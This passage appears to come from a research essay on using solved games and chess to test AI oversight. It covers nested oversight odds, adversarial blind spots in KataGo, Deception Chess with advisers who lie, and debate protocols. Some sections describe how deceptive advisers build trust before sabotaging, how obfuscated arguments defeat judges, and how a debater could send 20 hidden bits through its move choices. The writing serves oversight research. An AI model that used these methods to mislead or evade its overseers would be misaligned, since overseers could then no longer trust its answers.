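The estimated rates already include the possible benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues divide the total gap in general ability into *n* equal steps and multiply the steps' success rates, because every step must succeed. They then choose the *n* that gives the highest product.

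Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, the target adversary is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the overall success rate to 16%.

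In this example, an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally able adversary, and intermediate models can use that advantage. In the earlier example with Small, the adversary's rating rises faster than the overseer's. Small oversees Large successfully 36% of the time, and Large oversees the new model successfully 24% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 9% of the time, compared with 15% when Small oversees the new model directly.

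Engels and colleagues measured single steps rather than running these chains, and they assumed that each step would succeed or fail independently. If a model that wrongly passed one check then helped the next model to pass, the true success rate would be lower than the product of the single-step rates. They note that such dependencies could also help the overseer.

The adversaries had a prompt telling them to deceive but no training in it, and an adversary trained against a particular overseer might do much better. Each game had only one main configuration, so the Mafia slopes, for example, may change with a second mafia member or with villagers of mixed ability. In Debate, the two debaters always argued against each other in good faith, but more advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. I would therefore use the method to compare settings within one experiment and put little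 weight on the percentages themselves.

### Cycles and luck

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent cycles of wins like those in the tic-tac-toe tournaments between language models. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of their games, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Separate ratings for overseers and adversaries do not solve the problem. Suppose overseer A catches 90% of false claims about captures but only 10% of false claims about long-term plans, and overseer B does the reverse. One adversary always lies about captures and another always lies about plans. All four ratings are equal, so the formula predicts a 50% success rate in every pairing, but the real rate is either 90% or 10%. The experimenter can find such cases by comparing the predicted and measured rates in each cell of the win matrix.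 If they differ by more than chance would explain, the measured rate is the better estimate for that pair.

Luck creates a different problem because it compresses rating gaps. Suppose the stronger player would win 99% of games decided by skill, a lead of about 800 Elo, but a coin toss decides half of all games. The stronger player's win rate falls to 74.5%, and the measured lead falls to 186 Elo. Even a perfect player couldn't expect to win more than 75% of such games, so no measured lead could exceed about 191 Elo.

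The size of the lead also depends on what counts as one contest. If the same two players play best-of-nine matches, the stronger one wins about 95% of them, a lead of roughly 500 Elo, even though neither player's ability has changed. Ratings from poker and chess are therefore not comparable, and two players can have similar ratings in a game of chance despite a large gap in judgement. Measuring accuracy against known values avoids this problem, because the experimenter can grade each decision without waiting for the outcome.

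### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Cycles can still occur with very strong players, even though most of their obvious weaknesses should be gone. Wang and colleagues found one in Go. Their attacking program beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level of search at which it is much stronger than the best human players, yet ordinary amateurs beat the attacking program. A rating based only on the games against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo.

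The attacker trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its response in any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

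More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% when it examined ten million. Examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. If the problem were only a short search horizon, such a large increase in search should have helped much more.

Before the cyclic attack was found, an earlier attacker had tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too soon and ending the game while behind. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it learned the cyclic attack.

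KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the network then learned to resist it. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the blind spot.

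| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every program in the table still lost a large share of games to an attacker. These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defended programs used different amounts of search. All the attacks use some form of the ring. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but a network that had learned to stop one often couldn't stop another.

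Tseng and colleagues also found a way to attack the December 2023 network without using a ring. The network needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then prevented it from recapturing. The attacker was trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

The defences partly worked. The December 2023 network never lost to the original ring attacker, and the nine-round network beat nearly all the attacks it had already met. A fresh attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round network when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their tests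 cover networks up to May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method caused it. A program trained only by self-play rarely encounters strategies it would never choose. A game-playing overseer trained this way could have similar blind spots that a much lower-rated agent could exploit.

An ordinary test set would probably miss these blind spots, because it contains few of the positions an attacker would target. In a solved game, the experimenter could search for them by training a separate agent against a frozen copy of the overseer. The agent would be rewarded for every false claim the overseer accepts, and the game's exact values would confirm that the claims are false. The experimenter would then report the overseer's error rate on those claims, its ordinary error rate, and the amount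 of training the agent needed. The amount of training matters because a low error rate after a short search is much weaker evidence that the overseer is reliable than the same rate after a long one.

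## Testing weak players with stronger advisers

A weak chess player with stronger advisers, some of whom may want the player to lose, is in much the same position as an overseer. Researchers have proposed several versions of this setup as an experiment, and volunteers have played two full games.

### Friendly and deceptive oracles

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training chess programs as oracles, AI systems that can act only by sending messages. At the start of a game, the player receives one oracle at random. A friendly oracle is trained to help the player win, and a deceptive one is trained to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each type but not which type is giving the advice. Both types are far stronger than the player and the opponent, who are equal in strength.

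The probability of a deceptive oracle has to be high enough that always obeying is worse than always ignoring the advice. Let *N* be the player's expected score without advice, *F* the score from always obeying a friendly oracle and *D* the score from always obeying a deceptive one. Obeying then pays only if the probability of a friendly oracle is above

(*N* − *D*)/(*F* − *D*)

Against an equal opponent, *N* is 0.5, so the threshold is about 50% if *F* is close to 1 and *D* is close to 0. Against a much stronger opponent, *N* might be 0.1, which lowers the threshold to about 10%. A player who would otherwise almost certainly lose should therefore follow even an adviser who is probably lying. Miller and colleagues warn that such cases are not useful for learning about how players judge advice, and suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning to spot them.

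A friendly oracle also has to earn the player's trust, and the paper uses a game with doors to show when this is possible. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle recommends one each time. A friendly oracle recommends the great prize first. A deceptive oracle would never give that prize away, so a player who finds it can trust the next recommendation. A second version adds a trap that does far more harm than the prize does good, but only if the player opens its door second. A deceptive oracle would give up the prize to set up the trap, so good early advice no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. Chess resembles the version with the trap, because one bad move can outweigh many good ones.

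The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It suggests making the player choose a move before seeing the advice, then allowing only that move or a recommended one, to measure how often the advice changes the player's decision. The main result would be the probability of friendliness below which a trained player ignores its oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because the oracle would have to be more likely to be friendly before the player used its advice.

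### The two Deception Chess games

In 2023, volunteers played a series of chess games based on a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted to know whether people could use AI systems for alignment research without being able to tell which systems were honest. Each game had one player, a computer opponent and three advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The opponent was meant to be stronger than the player but weaker than the advisers. The organiser, who posts as Zane, describes the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023).

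| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 on the US federation's scale | New to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 on the same scale | Komodo 10, listed at 1400 on Chess.com, probably too high |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
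| Player's view of the advisers | 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser | Identified both deceivers |

The player who won misidentified the honest adviser, and the player who lost correctly identified both deceivers. Winning and knowing whom to trust are therefore separate outcomes, so an experiment should record both.

In the first game, the player concentrated on judging moves instead of testing the advisers. The player treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move and avoided positions that looked risky. The advisers suggested many moves that the player recognised as good but would not have considered alone.

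The deceivers mostly gave good advice in the first half of the game to build trust. One of them then tried to talk the player out of a queen move that all the advisers seemed to think was best, with a made-up warning that the queen would get trapped. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the deceiver had saved the player from a mistake that the honest adviser supported. This deceiver thought sabotage would probably have succeeded if the game had lasted another 15 moves, but the computer played badly and lost too soon.

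In the second game, one deceiver urged the player to capture a rook. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time, took the rook at once and lost the queen. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show why a suggestion was better.

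Two games show very little, because one win in two is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The first game also did not meet the condition that Miller and colleagues set. Based on the estimated ratings, the player would score about 9% alone, and the honest adviser about 85% against the same opponent. If obeying a deceiver always loses, a player who picked one adviser at random and obeyed them throughout would score about 28%. A player with no ability to judge advice could therefore have done better with advisers than without them.

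### Notation, time and hindsight

The beginner in the second game misread chess notation and played at least one move that nobody had recommended. The organiser listed this confusion and the short time limit as confounders. One critic replied that both were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who oversee AI will also be confused and rushed, and a good adviser should prevent such errors. Another reader objected that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even if every adviser were honest. The organiser agreed with this reader about the notation but accepted that the time limit was part of the design.

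A control game with only honest advisers would help to settle this, because if the player still lost, deception wasn't the main problem. Nobody ran one, although a volunteer had suggested it before the first game. The volunteer also pointed out that even three honest advisers might do harm if the player mixes moves from incompatible plans.

Readers disagreed about the time limit too. One proposed games of 20 to 30 minutes, to collect more results. The organiser replied that advice and discussion take too long for that. Very long games, however, give the advisers time to settle a dispute by playing out the position while the player watches. The organiser wanted to forbid this, since nobody can test a plan for controlling advanced AI somewhere else before using it on Earth. But playing out positions is hard to ban without also banning concrete argument, because each reply of the form "then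 Black plays this" adds another move. One reader suggested allowing each adviser one recommendation and one answer to a question from the player.

Over a whole game, the player can also learn whom to trust by seeing how earlier advice turned out. One commenter thought this made the test unrepresentative and preferred single moves. The organiser thought whole games were somewhat realistic, because a deceptive AI might present a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws. An experimenter could separate the two tests by giving the advisers new labels for each position in some trials and fixed labels in others.

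Another suggestion was to use an opponent weaker than the player. A win would then mean little, but a loss would be strong evidence that the advice had done harm.

### Whole games or single positions

Most moves in a game reveal little about whether the player can judge advice. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured this with honest advice between engines. Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 played each other, and a third copy, set to 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games.

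| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random point | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

The program timed a single move by comparing the expected gain from helping now with that from waiting for a better chance. One well-timed move helped far more than five random ones. Keren did not test harmful advice, but a deceiver could presumably use the same method to choose when to lie. A whole game may then contain only one or two decisions that matter, and its result also depends on luck.

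Single positions let the experimenter test a critical decision every time. After a reader, Richard Willis, proposed them, the organiser set out criteria in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*. Each position should have one clearly best move, preferably one that decides the game. The advisers should nearly always find this move, and the player should be unable to. Most positions should depend on long-term advantages instead of short tactics, because a player can often check a tactic without trusting the advisers.

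A public trial, *AI debate* (2023), showed how hard it is to choose such positions. Its author wrote a fixed argument between two imaginary AIs about whether Black should exchange queens. Three readers, one of them rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, preferred the exchange, which was the weaker move. One of the three had first favoured the better move, but changed sides because the AI defending it gave a line too long to check. The author conceded that the two moves were too close in strength for a good test.

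The two moves in the trial's other position differed much more in strength. An engine estimated that one pawn move left White about two pawns ahead and that the rival move left White about two pawns behind. A reader questioned both AIs at length, then chose the losing move, with 75% confidence that the AI defending it was honest. The reader had never asked the honest AI about the capture that refuted that move.

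A position separates judging from calculating if the player can't find the refutation of a bad move but can check it when shown it. The experimenter can select such positions by testing them on a separate group of players with the same rating. Working alone, these players should choose between the bad move and the better one only a little better than chance. After seeing the refutation, nearly all should choose correctly. If they still can't, the position mainly tests whom they trust. If they do well from the start, they are probably calculating the answer themselves.

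Positions that fail the check with a refutation should stay in the experiment, because real oversight may include cases where no short argument is enough, but they should be scored separately. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players, especially non-experts, to follow. An honest engine can therefore give correct advice that the player cannot check.

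Published puzzles are also a problem because an adviser can look up the answer and a language model may have memorised it. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* avoids this by using 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In a later form of Deception Chess, Land has players discuss only the quality of moves in particular positions, then compare their assessments with a hidden answer. Some rounds may have no deceivers, which is a useful control because Land thinks almost any human advice looks deceptive when the opponent is strong enough.

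### Engines and language models as advisers

Weak players have done well with strong advisers whose mistakes were not deliberate. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an undated draft on the website of the computer scientist Ken Regan, discusses freestyle chess, in which people may consult several programs during a game. People far below master level beat the same programs playing without human help, partly by choosing between moves when the programs recommended different ones.

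The draft uses a puzzle to explain how this is possible. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one position, and every game ends in a win or a loss. A player who can't evaluate positions can still let the program play against itself after each legal move. If the recommended move leads to a loss and another leads to a win, the player switches. A single error can't make both results misleading in a way that matters, so the player and program together play perfectly. The method requires playing positions out, which the Deception Chess organiser wanted to forbid, and it assumes that nobody planned the errors.

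Language models can now serve as advisers that explain their moves. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built QUEEN, which connects a small language model to a strong chess network (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). They estimate its rating at 2697 on Lichess's scale for fast games, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071.

QUEEN gives a recommended move, an expected line of play and a verbal explanation. An experimenter could first show the player only the move, then add the line, then the explanation, to see which part improves the player's judgement. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training, so versions saved during training could serve as advisers of different strengths with a similar style. A deceptive adviser would need different training, because QUEEN learned to explain moves it rates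 as good.

### Training on a weaker model's puzzle answers

A weak overseer can also affect a stronger system by supplying its training labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with chess puzzles as one of their tasks. They trained a small model on correct solutions, then trained a larger model on the small model's imperfect answers. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct solutions. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

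(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the student 50%, and the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

On chess puzzles, students recovered little of the performance gap when the supervisor was much smaller. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas on language tasks the share generally rose with student size. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped with the puzzles. This resembles nested oversight, but the supervisors' errors were unintentional and no student was trying to exploit them.

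QUEEN's first teacher was GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN on the explanations that contained no illegal moves or mistakes, and it ended up more than 600 points above GPT-5.6-Sol. This is only weak evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, because QUEEN contains a chess network of near-superhuman strength and Stockfish helped to screen its training data.

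### A trial with 35 players and 100 positions

Suppose the players are rated about 1200 and the advisers about 2000 on the same scale. The experimenter chooses 100 chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, so that endgame tables can supply exact answers. Each question offers two moves, only one of which keeps a win. In a pilot, players at this level should choose correctly about 60% of the time, and advisers at least 95% of the time.

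For every position, advisers write one argument for each move, 200 arguments in all. Because the arguments are written, the advisers can't play the position out, but the player also can't ask them questions. The player chooses a move, sees any advice and then makes a final choice.

| Condition | What the player receives | Positions per player |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The same extra time to think | 20 |
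| Honest adviser | An argument for the right move, from an adviser the player knows is honest | 20 |
| Random adviser | A move chosen by coin toss, with no argument | 20 |
| Unknown adviser | An argument for the right move in half the positions and for the wrong one in the rest | 40 |

Players know that random and unknown advisers are right half the time. Copying an unknown adviser therefore scores 50%, below the 60% that players score alone, so the trial meets the condition that Miller and colleagues set. The random adviser shows how much a suggestion alone sways the player, and the difference between random and unknown advisers shows what the arguments add. Players who know their adviser is honest should score close to 100%. If they score only 90%, they probably lose the other ten points to confusion about notation or unjustified distrust.

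To detect a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 355

independent answers per condition. Answers from the same player are not independent, because some players are better than others. If the correlation between a player's answers is 0.05, then 20 answers per player raise the requirement by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 690. Thirty-five players provide 700. The unknown adviser gets 40 positions so that true and false advice each have 700 answers too.

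The positions form five blocks of 20, which rotate between groups of seven players so that each position appears equally often in every condition and no player sees the same position twice. At three minutes per position, each player needs five hours.

Whole games would take far longer. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 30% to 40% requires about 355 games per condition, even if every game has a different player. At two and a half hours per game, that is almost 900 hours of play per condition, with a player and up to three advisers present throughout.

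If players accept 80% of the unknown adviser's true recommendations and 60% of its false ones, they are right 60% of the time, no better than without advice. Accepting only 40% of the false ones would raise their accuracy to 70%.

A second trial could pair players rated 1600 with advisers rated 2400. One Deception Chess volunteer predicted that stronger players would be much harder to deceive, even with the same rating gap. If that is right, the effect of an 800-point gap on oversight depends on how strong the players are, and the experimenter has to report both ratings.

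## Using game trees to test what debate can reach

The organiser of Deception Chess wanted to stop the advisers from settling a dispute by playing out the position. But in the theory of debate, playing it out is how a weak judge reaches the right verdict. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide questions it could not work through alone.

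### Rounds as alternating moves

Complexity theorists group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length *n* of the question. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n* is about 10^30. Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter here:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
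- NP contains the questions where a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time once someone supplies the right evidence. Finding that evidence may take far longer.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a polynomial-time program. Without a debate, it can answer questions in P. If one debater may offer evidence *x*, the judge can also answer questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes my check?", which are the NP questions. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the question becomes "is there an *x* that passes for every *y*?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

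The proof uses an older result that every PSPACE question can be written as such a chain with a polynomial-time check at the end. One debater, Alice, makes the "there is" choices, and the other, Bob, makes the "for every" choices. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

A board game has this form. "White wins" means that White has a move such that, for every Black reply, White has another move, and so on until the rules decide the result. Kovařík and Carey describe a Go match as a debate in which each move is an argument that "my strategy is the better one".

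Questions outside games can take the same form, such as counting primes, one of Irving and colleagues' examples. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says 97 below 512 and 76 above. The first count is right, so the second must be wrong, and Bob points to it. After ten divisions only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done ten additions and one test instead of about a thousand tests. But Bob had to know which half contained the error each time, so he had to be able to count the primes himself.

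### One line of 9×9 Hex

Players can fill a 9×9 Hex board in up to 81! sequences, or about 6 × 10^120. The judge reads only one of them, which has at most 81 moves and fits in 567 bits, since seven bits are enough to name a cell. The judge checks that every stone went on an empty cell and then traces the winning chain, without needing to know whether any of the moves were good.

A single line of play can stand for the whole game tree only because strong players chose its moves. If Black can force a win and plays perfectly, Black wins whatever White tries. So if White loses along the best line it could find, that is evidence that White would lose along the other lines too. A game between two weak players is much poorer evidence. The question also has to be about a particular position, since we already know the first player wins from the empty board.

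More depth or branching adds little work for the judge but a lot for the debaters. The last column of this table uses the earlier estimate for ideal alpha-beta pruning, 2*b*^(*d*/2).

| Legal moves | Plies | Bits in one line | Positions a debater must search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 34,000 |
| 14 | 10 | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 7 | 20 | 60 | 565 million |

Doubling the number of legal moves makes the debaters' search 32 times larger and gives the judge one more bit to read per move. If the game is twice as long instead, the search grows by a factor of almost 17,000, while the amount the judge has to read doubles.

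If the judge can compare any two options, the debate can be short however many options there are. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best holiday destination. Alice names one, and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough whether there are ten destinations or a million.

The judge can also read much less than a full line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to inspect. Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that step's result and its two inputs, which takes about log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a calculation with *m* elementary steps. If checking a finished Hex game took 100,000 such steps, the judge would need 20 bits instead of 567.

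Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most a few. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

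### Hex, chess and Go on growing boards

A complexity class describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it can apply to *n*×*n* Hex but not to 9×9 Hex. A fixed board has a fixed number of positions, so in principle a table could list the winner of each one, and looking up an answer would take constant time. The 9×9 table could have up to 3^81 entries, about 4 × 10^38, so nobody could build it, but complexity classes don't account for the size of a fixed table.

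Hex on an *n*×*n* board is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the game tree one line at a time, storing only the current line of at most *n*² moves. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that the game is PSPACE-complete, so any PSPACE question can be efficiently translated into a Hex position. Deciding who wins from Hex positions on boards of increasing size is therefore as hard as any problem the debate theorem covers.

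Games of chess and Go can last much longer than games of Hex. EXPTIME contains the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that *n*×*n* chess is EXPTIME-complete if game length is unlimited. J. M. Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go with the basic ko rule, which forbids only an immediate return to the previous position, but the proof doesn't cover superko. In these games a forced win can take exponentially many moves, and then the judge could not read even one line of play. Irving and colleagues note that professional Go games very rarely exceed 400 moves, but that researchers have constructed artificial games with more than 10^47 moves.

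P and EXPTIME were proved to be different classes in the 1960s, so no polynomial-time method can play *n*×*n* chess perfectly. PSPACE lies between the two and must differ from at least one of them. Most complexity theorists expect it to differ from both. If PSPACE turned out to equal EXPTIME, the debate theorem would cover unlimited chess.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by limiting the length of the game. Irving and colleagues list turn-limited Go among their examples of PSPACE problems. Making the fifty-move rule an automatic draw also limits the length of chess, because only captures and pawn moves restart the count, and an *n*×*n* board allows only polynomially many of them. A debater can also claim that a game is too long to decide. The two sides then play for, say, 100 moves, and if the opponent cannot finish the game by then, the judge records the question as undecided.

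The theorem is a proof about perfect players, so experiments on real boards cannot confirm or refute it, but they can measure how much computation imperfect debaters need as the board grows. The size of the tree is a poor guide to that computation. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 Hex multiplies the number of orders of play by about 5 × 10^31 and gives the judge up to 17 more moves to read, but Jones's agents needed only about seven times as much training compute to play the larger board perfectly. However, those agents played from the normal start, and a dishonest debater may steer towards positions where good play is much harder to learn.

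### Obfuscated arguments

The main objection to the theorem is that real debaters are not perfect. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false, the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic of a sound argument would say the same. In their examples of sound arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably unreasonable.

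They also give a recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for that claim, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore be almost certain of relying on some false claims without needing to know which ones are false.

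Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a product of two primes that is too large for either debater to factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

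Hex has a close counterpart, because the proof that the first player wins doesn't identify a winning move. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the second player wins on a very large empty board, and the debate consists of playing the game. The honest debater knows the claim is false but may lose because it can't find the winning moves. If the rules let it present the short proof instead, it could refute the claim at once. Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends partly on which kinds of reply the debate allows.

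Even tic-tac-toe shows how quickly the chance of finding a refutation can fall. Suppose an agent falsely claims that opening in the corner wins for X. A critic plays O, searches two plies ahead, and chooses at random when the search doesn't determine a move. Only one of the eight replies, the centre, refutes the claim. If X then takes the opposite corner, four of O's six replies hold the draw. A two-ply search finds the blocks O needs after that, so the critic succeeds in 1/8 × 4/6, or one-twelfth, of debates. A longer game would have more such factors to multiply.

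Barnes and Christiano conclude that this drastically reduces what debate can reach. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have a proof of polynomial length that a randomised program can check in polynomial time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the primary way a debate protocol could fail to produce the answers it should.

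### Cross-examination and complete written arguments

Barnes and Christiano had earlier introduced cross-examination to deal with vague statements. A debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that has no record of which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. An opponent that changes the meaning of a term to suit each part will therefore contradict itself. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, where the evidence for an answer can be exponentially long.

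Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either and can answer every question consistently. It also adds little to a debate that consists only of game moves, since the meaning of a move isn't ambiguous.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) combines cross-examination with a complete written argument. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

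The main assumption is that the honest debater can produce a complete argument of polynomial length and that a person could check every step of it. If human judgments vary at random, small changes in their probabilities must also have only a limited effect on the final answer, or more judgments will be needed.

A full table for a solved game can serve as such an argument. Alice writes down the value of every Connect Four position. If her value for the empty board is wrong, at least one entry must contradict either the entries one move later or the rules for a finished game. Bob points to such an entry, and identifying it takes 43 bits in a table of 4.53 trillion positions. The judge applies backward induction to that position and its seven or fewer successors. The judge needs no skill at Connect Four, but both debaters need the table or the means to compute it.

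For 9×9 Hex, the full argument is too long to write out. A complete winning strategy for the first player might have to cover 80 × 78 × … × 2 sequences of replies, or about 9 × 10^59. Many of these sequences lead to the same positions, but even if each position were stored only once, there would be far too many to list.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) raises a different concern about cross-examination. Reaching a correct verdict does not limit what else a debater communicates during the debate. For example, a debater with two equally good moves at each of 20 turns in a game could use its choices to send 20 bits of unrelated information.

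### Arguments that survive a few errors

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a smaller claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward is proportional to his error.

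Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

Bob can also use low probabilities to cast doubt on a sound argument. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. They also assume that a debater of Alice's ability can answer every smaller claim. Bob's guarantee requires neither assumption, but it holds only on average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in a July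 2026 version of the paper, after finding an error in the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the restriction to averages. It illustrates stability with a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, because at most 49 can support it. Checking one of the 66 at random then finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she says that exactly 50 do, a single error could overturn the claim, and a random check may find that error only 2% of the time. The sensitivity of the argument, written ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

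Under their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. If her original claim is false and the argument has *d* levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, even if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, which would produce 9.5 billion final claims. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would therefore almost certainly expose the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments than this if the only way to learn a judgment is to ask for it.

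Game trees are a bad case for these protocols. A claimed win is false if even one reply refutes it, so a position with *b* replies has a sensitivity of *b*. Alice's own turns don't add to the sensitivity, because she names a single move on each. Over 20 plies with seven moves each, if Bob picks replies at random, he might catch her only once in 7^10 (282 million) debates. A complete winning strategy has the same number of lines, so random challenges take no less work than checking the whole strategy.

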